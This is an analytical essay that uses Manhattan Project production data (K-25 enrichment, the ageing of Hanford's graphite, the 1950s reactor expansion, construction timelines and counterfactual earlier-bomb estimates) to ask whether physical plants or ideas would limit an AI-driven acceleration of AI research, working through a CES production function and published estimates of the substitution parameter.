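K-25 then took over the work of the calutrons. By 20 July 1946 it could enrich uranium to 60%. Y-12 could not accept uranium that rich, so for a time the operators had to dilute it to 30%. The Army worried about enriching it further, because enough highly enriched uranium in one place could start a chain reaction inside the plant. After consulting several scientists, the Army decided that the risk was manageable with precautions, and K-25 reached 94% on 28 November. Los Alamos wanted 95%, but this was hard to reach because the cascade also concentrated uranium-234, a rare isotope that is lighter than uranium-235 and was of little use. The laboratory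 accepted 93.7%, and on 26 December the Army cut back Y-12.

K-25 and K-27 were then making 2.56 kg a day with 3,432 stages. The first plan for K-25 had called for 4,600 stages to make 1 kg a day. The stages in the two designs were not all the same size, but the operators had already found in 1945 that their stages worked better than expected.

The Army expected to save at least $2 million a month by closing most of Y-12, which came to at least $28,000 per kilogram at 70 kg a month.

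### Hanford's reactors age

The table gives the average amount of plutonium that Hanford separated each month, calculated from Wellerstein's running totals.

| Quarter | Plutonium per month (kg) |
|---|---|
| October–December 1945 | 19.2 |
| January–March 1946 | 16.4 |
| April–June 1946 | 15.8 |
| July–September 1946 | 12.5 |
| October–December 1946 | 10.9 |
| January–March 1947 | 8.9 |

The main problem was the graphite. Neutrons knock carbon atoms out of place, and over time this makes the blocks swell. According to the Manhattan District, the swelling bent the fuel tubes and pushed against the reactor's shield. It could eventually have jammed the safety rods, which had to drop in to stop the reactor in an emergency. Engineers expected slugs to start sticking in the tubes within about two years. In late 1946, one tube they were measuring was bending another 2 mm every month. The damaged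 graphite also stored energy that it might release suddenly as heat.

The damage increased with use, so if all three reactors kept running, they might wear out at about the same time. In March 1946, during a visit by Nichols, the Army decided to keep one in reserve. The operators reduced power at B Reactor on 14 March and took it out of service five days later.

Hanford's operators were also running the other two reactors, D and F, at lower power. Both had reached 280 megawatts in the summer of 1945 but spent part of the following winter at 225. Two reactors at 225 megawatts would make 10 to 12 kg of plutonium a month. The lower figure uses Popp and colleagues' yield of 0.75 grams per megawatt per day, and the higher one uses the Manhattan District's 0.91 grams. Hanford separated an average of 11.7 kg a month in the second half of 1946, so the loss of reactor power is enough to explain the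 drop in output.

In August 1946 Los Alamos stopped accepting plutonium from slugs that had spent too long in a reactor, because it contained too much plutonium-240. The operators then had to remove slugs sooner, when each contained less plutonium. They also lowered the power again, partly to make the reactors last longer and partly to keep the right balance between plutonium and polonium, another bomb material that Hanford made.

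Some of the decline resulted from policy. Congress was still arguing about who should control atomic energy, and Groves, without instructions from his superiors, concentrated on saving money. Hanford's contractor workforce fell from 10,000 in September 1945 to 5,000 in December 1946.

The result was a plutonium shortage. In 1946 Hanford separated about 167 kg, one-fifth the weight of the uranium that Oak Ridge shipped, and two test explosions that summer used about 12 kg. Composite cores helped stretch the supply.

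In hindsight, the Army was too pessimistic about the reactors. B later restarted and ran until February 1968. The Manhattan District was already reporting that heat could restore damaged graphite, in one test reversing as much as 94% of the change in size. While B was idle, Hanford produced 5 or 6 kg less plutonium a month, nearly enough for a Nagasaki core. But in 1946 no production reactor had run for even two years, and losing all three at once would have been much worse than a year or two of lower output.

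### The expansion of the 1950s

The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947. In March the Joint Chiefs of Staff told it that the supply of weapons was "not adequate", and in August it announced two more reactors for Hanford. The Soviet test of 1949 and the Korean War led to further expansions, including a new plutonium site at Savannah River in South Carolina. The table uses figures from *Plutonium Acquisitions*, part of the Department of Energy's declassified plutonium inventory. Power is in megawatts.

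| Reactor | Started | Design power | Power by the early to mid-1960s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford B | September 1944 | 250 | 2,210 |
| Hanford D | December 1944 | 250 | 2,165 |
| Hanford F | February 1945 | 250 | 2,040 |
| Hanford H | October 1949 | 400 | 2,140 |
| Hanford DR | October 1950 | 250 | 2,015 |
| Hanford C | November 1952 | 650 | 2,500 |
| Hanford KW and KE | January and April 1955 | 1,800 each | 4,000 each |
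| Savannah River, five reactors | December 1953 – March 1955 | under 500 each | about 2,500 each |

KW and KE could run at 4,400 megawatts, but the Commission limited them to 4,000.

DuPont designed the three wartime reactors, B, D and F, for a combined power of 750 megawatts. By the spring of 1955 there were 13 reactors with a combined design power of about 8,000 megawatts, nearly 11 times as much. The operators then raised the total to about 33,600 megawatts, roughly four times the design power. B, D and F alone reached 6,415 megawatts, more than eight times their design power.

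The eight Hanford reactors of 1955 could have made about 1.5 tonnes of plutonium a year at their design power if they had never stopped, compared with 0.17 tonnes in 1946. At the power they reached in the early 1960s, they could have made nearly 6 tonnes a year. Actual output was lower because the reactors had to stop for refuelling and repairs and made other materials as well. Hanford produced 67.4 tonnes over its lifetime, an average of about 1.6 tonnes a year. Savannah River had produced 36.1 tonnes by 1988, as well as large amounts of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear weapons.

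For uranium, the Commission added three diffusion buildings at Oak Ridge between 1951 and 1954 and built two new plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio. Paducah started operating in 1952 and Portsmouth in September 1954. Portsmouth was making highly enriched uranium by 1956.

These plants needed enormous amounts of electricity. A kilogram of highly enriched uranium takes roughly 200 units of separative work if the tails contain 0.3% uranium-235, which comes to 500,000 kWh at 2,500 kWh per unit. Portsmouth later made about 6 tonnes a year of even more highly enriched uranium for naval reactors, seven times the weight that Oak Ridge shipped in 1946. That work alone would have used about 3 billion kWh a year, a constant load of about 360,000 kilowatts, which is one and a half times what K-25's own power station could supply.

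### Testing for a learning curve

Manufacturers often find that a product becomes cheaper as they gain experience. A learning curve is a particular version of this, in which the cost of a unit falls by a fixed share each time cumulative output doubles. If the first unit costs *C*, the *n*th costs

*C* × *n*^(−*b*),

and each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.32, for example, every doubling cuts the cost by about 20%.

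A proper test requires data on the cost per kilogram over time. Shipments can be used for a rough test if the daily cost of running Oak Ridge stayed the same, because the cost per kilogram would then fall as daily output rose. The last column of the table shows how much it would have fallen per doubling since the row above.

| Period | Shipped per day (kg) | Total shipped by the middle of the period (kg) | Fall in cost per doubling |
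|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April – 20 May 1945 | 0.21 | 42 | – |
| 12 August – 9 September 1945 | 0.84 | 93 | 70% |
| 2–30 December 1945 | 1.85 | 231 | 45% |
| 1946 | 2.3 | 676 | 13% |

A learning curve would give roughly the same percentage in every row. These percentages drop sharply, and in the spring of 1945 the implied cost even rose because shipments slowed. The assumption of constant daily cost is also weak, since Oak Ridge was adding diffusion stages and shutting down other equipment throughout the period. The early gains came largely from K-25's richer feed, and the large saving at the end of 1946 came from replacing one process with another. Experience must have helped too, but these figures don't show how much.

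Hanford fits this pattern even less well. Between the last quarter of 1945 and the last quarter of 1946, its cumulative output more than tripled while its monthly output fell by 43%. The workforce shrank by about half, so the labour needed for each kilogram barely changed. The operators learned a good deal from running the reactors, but the graphite wore out with use.

The time the operators took to bring each reactor to full power is clearer evidence of learning. B took 131 days, D took 56 and F took only 11. The xenon trouble caused some of B's delay, but some was deliberate. According to the Manhattan District, the operators waited to load B's last 500 tubes until they had filled D without cooling water, to make sure that the safety rods could control a full reactor. F's operators did not have to repeat that work. Three reactors are too few to establish a fixed rate of learning.

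The later increases in power took money and new equipment as well as learning. The Commission made major upgrades to all the older Hanford reactors in the 1950s. At Savannah River it installed larger pumps and pipes and more heat exchangers, and engineers improved the fuel and the flow of coolant. The R reactor there shut down for new pumps in April 1958 and was running again in July. Higher power probably put more strain on the fuel. Hanford had 35 slug failures in the first quarter of 1958 and 47 in the second.

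Uranium was scarce, but the wartime separation process recovered only the plutonium and left the uranium in the waste. From January 1952, a solvent process at Hanford recovered both. That year the Commission also converted U Plant, the spare wartime canyon, to extract uranium from the waste tanks.

### How fast the second generation went up

If inexperience had been the main reason the wartime plants took so long to build, later plants should have taken less time. The intervals in this table are only roughly comparable because they start at different points.

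| Plant | From | To | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25 | work on main building, September 1943 | last part handed over, September 1945 | 24 |
| K-27 | start of construction, April 1945 | completion, December 1945 | 8 |
| Hanford B | work on reactor building, October 1943 | first chain reaction, September 1944 | 11 |
| Hanford H | public announcement, August 1947 | start-up, October 1949 | 26 |
| Hanford DR | public announcement, August 1947 | start-up, October 1950 | 38 |
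| Hanford KW | 13% complete, May 1953 | start-up, January 1955 | 19 |

The H reactor started 26 months after it was announced, while B started 20 months after Groves approved the Hanford site. The last 87% of KW's construction took longer than all of the work on B's reactor building, though KW was designed for seven times the power. The builders of the 1950s used their experience to make bigger reactors rather than to finish them sooner. Like their predecessors, they also missed their dates by a few months. In mid-1953 the Commission expected the first Savannah River reactor to start that September and KW in October 1954, and each started about three months late.

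Hanford's expansion of 1947–49 cost about $350 million, compared with $230 million for the original construction. Postwar inflation accounts for some of the increase. The expansion included only two reactors, but also a plant for making plutonium metal, 42 waste tanks and a lot of housing.

These projects are a poor guide to how quickly a reactor could be built, because the Commission was not working under wartime pressure, at least before Korea. K-27 is a better guide for diffusion plants. The Army built it with wartime urgency, and its builders copied a section of K-25, so the barrier, the pumps and the factories that made them already existed. The builders finished 540 stages in eight months. K-25 had more than five times as many stages but took only three times as long, even though nobody could make a good barrier when work on the plant began.

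The shortest times in this record are eight months to build a modest copy of a diffusion plant and eleven months to build a reactor. More labour might have shortened them, but nothing built in the following decade suggests that familiarity with the design could have cut them to a few months.

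## What better knowledge could have saved, and what this suggests about AI

If Groves and his advisers had known in September 1942 everything the project later learned, they could probably have had a bomb in the autumn of 1944, nine or ten months before the New Mexico test. An earlier decision to build could have saved about another year. These estimates are rough, but the project's dates limit how wrong they could be.

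### Delays that knowledge could have removed

Each figure in the table is the most time that removing one delay could have saved if everything else had happened as it did. The last column gives a judgment of whether people could have avoided the delay by reasoning from what they already knew.

| Delay | Largest saving | Could reasoning alone have removed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Late decision to build | about 12 months, both bombs | Largely: Frisch and Peierls had the main argument in March 1940 |
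| No working centrifuge | 5 months, uranium bomb | Perhaps: the techniques existed, but nobody had combined them |
| No barrier for K-25 | under 9 months, uranium bomb | No: it took trials in pilot plants |
| Faults and lost uranium at Y-12 | 3 months, uranium bomb | In part |
| Late use of S-50 | 1 month, uranium bomb | Yes: the reviewers had the facts in January 1943 |
| Trouble with implosion | 3 weeks, plutonium bomb; 4 months, uranium bomb | No: it took test explosions |
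| Xenon in the reactors | 1–2 weeks of plutonium, but no earlier test | In part: a twelve-hour run of an existing reactor would have revealed it |

The figure for S-50 is higher than the week the plant actually saved, because it assumes Y-12 had the slightly enriched feed from the start. Y-12's output would then have been up to a fifth larger, and Oak Ridge would have shipped enough uranium for a bomb in mid-June 1945 instead of mid-July.

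Implosion has two figures because it could also have reduced the uranium needed for a bomb. If Los Alamos had mastered implosion early and needed only half of the gun bomb's 64 kg of uranium, it would have had enough by 25 March 1945, almost four months before Oak Ridge shipped the rest. The reduction to half is an assumption, but after the New Mexico test Groves and Oppenheimer each proposed using uranium in implosion bombs.

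Even a perfect reasoner in 1942 could not have deduced how to make a good barrier, or measured reactor-made plutonium before there was a reactor to make it. The delays that careful thought could most clearly have prevented were the late start and the late use of S-50. In both cases, an official committee had received the facts but did not see what followed from them.

### Steps that knowledge could not remove

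Some steps take time however well people understand them. The table follows the plutonium route from the first work on a reactor building to a finished bomb, using the best pace the project reached or, for the last step, expected to reach in August 1945.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Building a production reactor | 11 months |
| Bringing it from its first run to full power | 11 days |
| Irradiating the slugs | 100 days |
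| Letting them cool | 35 days |
| Separating the plutonium | 38 days |
| Making the core and delivering the bomb | 22 days |
| Total | about 18 months |

Construction of B Reactor began in October 1943, 21 months before the New Mexico test. Perfect knowledge would have cut these 21 months by only about three. Removing slugs early could have shortened the irradiation time, but it would have meant more work for the separation plant.

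Better knowledge could have saved more time before construction began. Groves approved the Hanford site in January 1943, and DuPont spent most of the following months deciding how to cool the reactors and designing them. With finished plans, builders might have started on the first reactor that spring, once the Army had the land and a camp to house them. Eighteen months later would have been the autumn of 1944.

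That date is optimistic, because it could have been met only if the separation plant, the slugs and the explosives had all been ready on time. Better knowledge of physics would not have eased Hanford's shortage of workers either.

The uranium route also had unavoidable waits. Filling a cascade with uranium-235 takes months, and even K-27, which copied a proven design, took eight months to build.

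### Why the savings do not add up

The largest savings for the uranium bomb add up to 34 months. That would put the bomb in early October 1942, before the project had decided which plants to build.

These savings cannot be added together because most of them come from relieving the same shortage. Suppose one plant needs 18 months to make enough uranium for a bomb. A second plant of the same size cuts the wait to nine months, saving nine, but a third cuts it to six, saving only three. The savings from a working centrifuge and an early barrier would have overlapped in this way, since uranium from one would have reduced the amount needed from the other.

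Ord draws the requirements for a bomb as a diagram that separates necessary steps from alternatives. A bomb has to wait for every necessary step, but only for the earliest of the alternatives. The first bomb of any kind needed either uranium or plutonium, so once one route was far ahead, improving the other would have produced more bombs but would not have made the first one arrive sooner.

Speeding up two parts of the project together can also save more time than the total saved by speeding up each alone. An earlier implosion design alone would have saved about three weeks, and earlier plutonium alone would have saved no time, but having both six months earlier would have made the bomb ready six months earlier.

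Unlike later delays, the late start held up every route to fissile material. Starting a year earlier would have saved a year on top of whatever the planners could have saved later, provided that the necessary science was also ready a year sooner.

### Published estimates of an earlier bomb

Wellerstein thinks that when the bombs were ready depended mainly on when serious production work began. He suggests that if the Americans had been convinced in 1940 instead of 1941, the test might have come in July 1944. His estimate shifts the whole timetable a year earlier without shortening it.

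Wellerstein (2014) explains in *A bomb without Einstein?* that by early 1941 the Uranium Committee had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. He doubts that Einstein's letter made much difference to when the bomb was built, but he thinks the United States would probably not have had one by the summer of 1945 without the push from the British.

A full year may slightly overstate the saving. In 1940 nobody had identified plutonium or built a calutron, so a programme that began then would have started without two of its three eventual production methods. More money would have brought those discoveries forward, but perhaps not by a year. The United States was also still at peace, and Roosevelt is unlikely to have spent two billion dollars on an untested idea.

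Popp and colleagues' account suggests that the early work could have gone much faster. They count about three years of basic research, from mid-1939 to mid-1942, and about three more years to produce four bombs. They consider three years roughly the time such a project needs for production. The research took so long mostly because small groups did it on their own initiative. Frisch and Peierls apparently wrote their memorandum in only a few days. If the research had taken one year, the same three years of production would have ended in mid-1943.

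That is an extreme case, because some of the research depended on earlier results. For Germany, the same paper allows four years even if nothing went badly wrong. It concludes that Germany might have had a few plutonium bombs ready in 1944 if it had begun an aggressive programme by about mid-1940.

Gregory Benford argues that six more months of work would have solved the centrifuge's engineering problems "without question" and given the United States a bomb in the spring of 1944. In his interview with Scientific American, he traces the idea to a lunchtime remark by the physicist Edward Teller, who told him that choosing gaseous diffusion had delayed the end of the war by about a year.

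Benford's six months covers the invention but leaves out most of the time needed to manufacture the centrifuges. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 51 kg of uranium-235. To make that much between January and the end of April 1944, a plant would have had to produce about 420 grams a day, four times what the planners of 1942 intended. By their early estimate, that would have required about 24,000 centrifuges, which Westinghouse would have taken two years to build at the rate it offered.

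### When early knowledge would have hurt

Ord adds a case in which knowing more might have made things worse. Los Alamos learned about plutonium-240 in the spring of 1944, when Hanford was well advanced and people had already thought of implosion. Ord suggests that if the planners had foreseen the problem at the start, they might well have given up on plutonium, because implosion was so hard.

This seems plausible for late 1942, when the project was trying to narrow down its methods and had just dropped the centrifuge. Without Hanford, the Army would have had only one bomb in August 1945.

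Similarly, Frisch and Peierls calculated a critical mass that was far too low. With the correct number, the British government might have concluded that a bomb could not be built during the war.

In both cases, people would have learned about an obstacle before they knew how to get around it. The estimate of autumn 1944 therefore applies to planners who knew both the problems and their solutions. Planners with only some of the later knowledge might have done worse than the real ones.

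### Thinking and capital in AI research

AI research now raises a related question. AI companies use their own systems to help develop the next ones, so the amount of thinking that goes into AI research could grow very quickly. Researchers disagree about how much faster progress would become if the supply of computers did not grow too.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a speed-up that fits years of AI progress into months or less. It notes that the leading AI companies are spending a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. Anthropic, one of these companies, reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026.

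Economists describe such questions with a production function, a formula for how much a process yields from given inputs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies a standard one to AI research:

*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*).

Here *Y* is the pace of improvement in AI software, *K* is capital (the computers available for research), and *L* is thinking, whether by people or machines. The weight *α* sets how much capital matters relative to thinking, and *ρ* describes how easily one can replace the other. If *ρ* is above zero, either can replace the other fairly well, but if it is below zero, both are needed.

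Let *α* be 0.5 and hold *K* at 1. When *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and the formula approaches

*Y* = 0.5^(1/*ρ*) = 2^(−1/*ρ*).

That is the ceiling, however much thinking is added. It is 2⁵, or 32, times the starting pace at *ρ* = −0.2, but only twice the starting pace at *ρ* = −1. The table shows how quickly output approaches the ceiling.

| *ρ* | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
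|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The value of *ρ* makes a fairly small difference with ten times as much thinking, but with a thousand times as much, it determines whether the acceleration is dramatic or modest.

Studies of other industries put *ρ* between about −1.2 and −0.15. The research group Epoch AI used a figure for American manufacturing, equivalent to −0.4, to argue that an acceleration driven by software alone would soon run out. Forethought thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0, mainly because AI researchers would become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous, and because more efficient software lets the same computers run more experiments. It also finds the low ceilings on progress hard to believe, since a *ρ* of −0.4 would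 mean that trillions of superhuman researchers could not make progress even six times as fast.

### What the bomb can show about *ρ*

The Manhattan Project can't supply a value for *ρ*. Measuring it would require cases in which thinking increased while the plants stayed the same, but the project expanded both at once. The outputs also differ, because Oak Ridge had to accumulate a fixed weight of uranium, while *Y* in the AI debate is a rate of improvement.

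The project's history is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on what is held fixed. Suppose planners could not change Y-12's buildings and machines, but could use them better. Recovering all the lost uranium would have raised shipments by 28%, and feed from S-50 could have raised them by another fifth, bringing them to about 1.5 times their actual level. If no other improvements were available, that ceiling would correspond to a *ρ* of about −1.6.

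If only the electricity had been fixed and planners could have replaced the machines, the ceiling would have been about 50, because a modern centrifuge does about 50 times as much separative work per kilowatt-hour as a diffusion plant. That ceiling corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.18.

Neither number is a real estimate, but both come from uranium enrichment, and they are further apart than the highest and lowest figures from the studies of other industries. They differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. Managers could improve the feed within months, while switching from diffusion to centrifuges took decades.

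Forethought makes much the same argument about economies in general. In the short run, extra workers soon run out of equipment, but over longer periods people invent methods that suit the new balance of labour and machines, and *ρ* moves towards zero. Forethought suggests that fast AI systems could reorganise in this way in days or weeks. The enrichment plants are evidence against that where reorganising means building something, but much weaker evidence where it means rewriting software.

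### Whether plants or ideas set the pace

The Manhattan Project can be read as showing that production plants limit how fast even very capable planners can move. The project had many of the best physicists alive, first claim on American economic resources and a commander who put speed before cost. Yet the shortest path to plutonium would still have taken a year and a half from the first work on the reactor. The Soviet programme had the American design and still waited years for its fissile material.

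AI research also has steps that greater intelligence may not shorten much. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading system can take three months or more, and that researchers need computers to test their ideas. They describe the evidence on whether limited computing power would hold back an intelligence explosion as mixed.

The most direct attempt to measure this, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), produced two opposite results. Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought so much more of it per employee that the result implies a *ρ* of about 0.6, a value at which there is no ceiling.

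Whitfill and Wu then assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest current systems. These experiments became more expensive as the systems grew. Under this assumption, the two inputs could hardly replace each other, so extra thinking without extra experiments would achieve almost nothing.

The data are too limited to choose between the two. There are only 27 yearly observations, and for lack of better information the paper assumes that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which makes the pessimistic result especially doubtful. Forethought had also objected to that result earlier because software progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the world's computers could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments.

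The other reading is that better ideas change which plants people need. Implosion reduced the material needed for each bomb, a good centrifuge would have reduced the size of the enrichment plant, and S-50 raised Y-12's output without adding calutrons. AI software has improved in a similar way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or by half about every nine months.

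This record is also inconclusive, because researchers found those improvements while their supply of computers was growing enormously. Cunningham and colleagues themselves say that algorithmic progress has depended on that growth.

They also tried to calculate whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. In their model, this requires each one-point rise in a common index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since the arrival of coding agents, programs that write and run code by themselves. They add that this figure has been rising, so the threshold may not be far away.

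*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that most models combine: growth in the share of research tasks that AI can do, and growth in how much research it does per unit of computing. Whether progress accelerates depends on the slower of the two, much as each bomb was ready only when both its material and its design were.

With computers and human staff held constant, an explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of them. The simulations leave out any shortage of computers for training or experiments, which is where the comparison with Oak Ridge would be most relevant.

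How much abundant thinking could achieve in AI research depends heavily on what researchers can learn from small experiments. In the Manhattan Project, tests on tiny samples predicted how Hanford's plutonium chemistry would behave, but good samples of K-25's barrier did not show that a factory could make it. AI researchers already predict some results for large systems from very small ones, as Chan and colleagues note, but nobody knows how widely this will work. If most AI research turns out to be like the chemistry, abundant thinking could achieve a great deal with existing computers, but if it is like the barrier, researchers will have to keep running large experiments to find out what goes wrong.

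### Software, chips and power

One weakness of the comparison is that software, unlike uranium, can be copied. A second Hiroshima-type bomb would have needed as much uranium as the first, but a company that has trained one AI system can copy it at almost no cost and run as many copies as its computers can hold. The company can also use a better algorithm on those computers immediately, whereas a better barrier had to be manufactured and installed before it was of any use.

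AI developers can also benefit from partial progress, because they don't have to accumulate a fixed amount of anything first. An AI system that is 70% as good as its makers hoped may still help them with their research, whereas the Army could not build a gun-type bomb with 70% of the uranium it required.

The reply is that computers come from factories and need power stations. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes AI that improves software, AI that designs better chips, and AI that uses robots to build more chips. New software takes about three months to have its full effect, because somebody has to train a new system. Better chip designs take many months to reach the computers, and new chip factories take years. Cunningham and colleagues also think shortages of power or capital may slow the growth of computing.

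The Manhattan Project is a fairly good guide to AI hardware. A chip factory depends on many suppliers, and one missing part can hold up the rest, as the barrier did at K-25.

AI might also speed up construction. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* guesses that AI systems directing human workers could raise physical output about tenfold, mostly by bringing ordinary workers and firms closer to the level of the best ones. Hanford would have gained from that, given how many of its workers quit. But total output could rise tenfold without any single building going up ten times as fast, since ten well-run crews could build ten reactors in the same eleven months that one reactor takes. The slugs would also still need their time in the reactor and the cooling pool.

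Forethought accepts that the physical side would start later and move more slowly. It estimates about a 50% chance that AI progress would accelerate through software alone, and about 90% if AI also takes over chip design and production. The second figure is higher because more computers would relieve the shortage of computing power that might stop software progress, though getting them would mean waiting for the factories.
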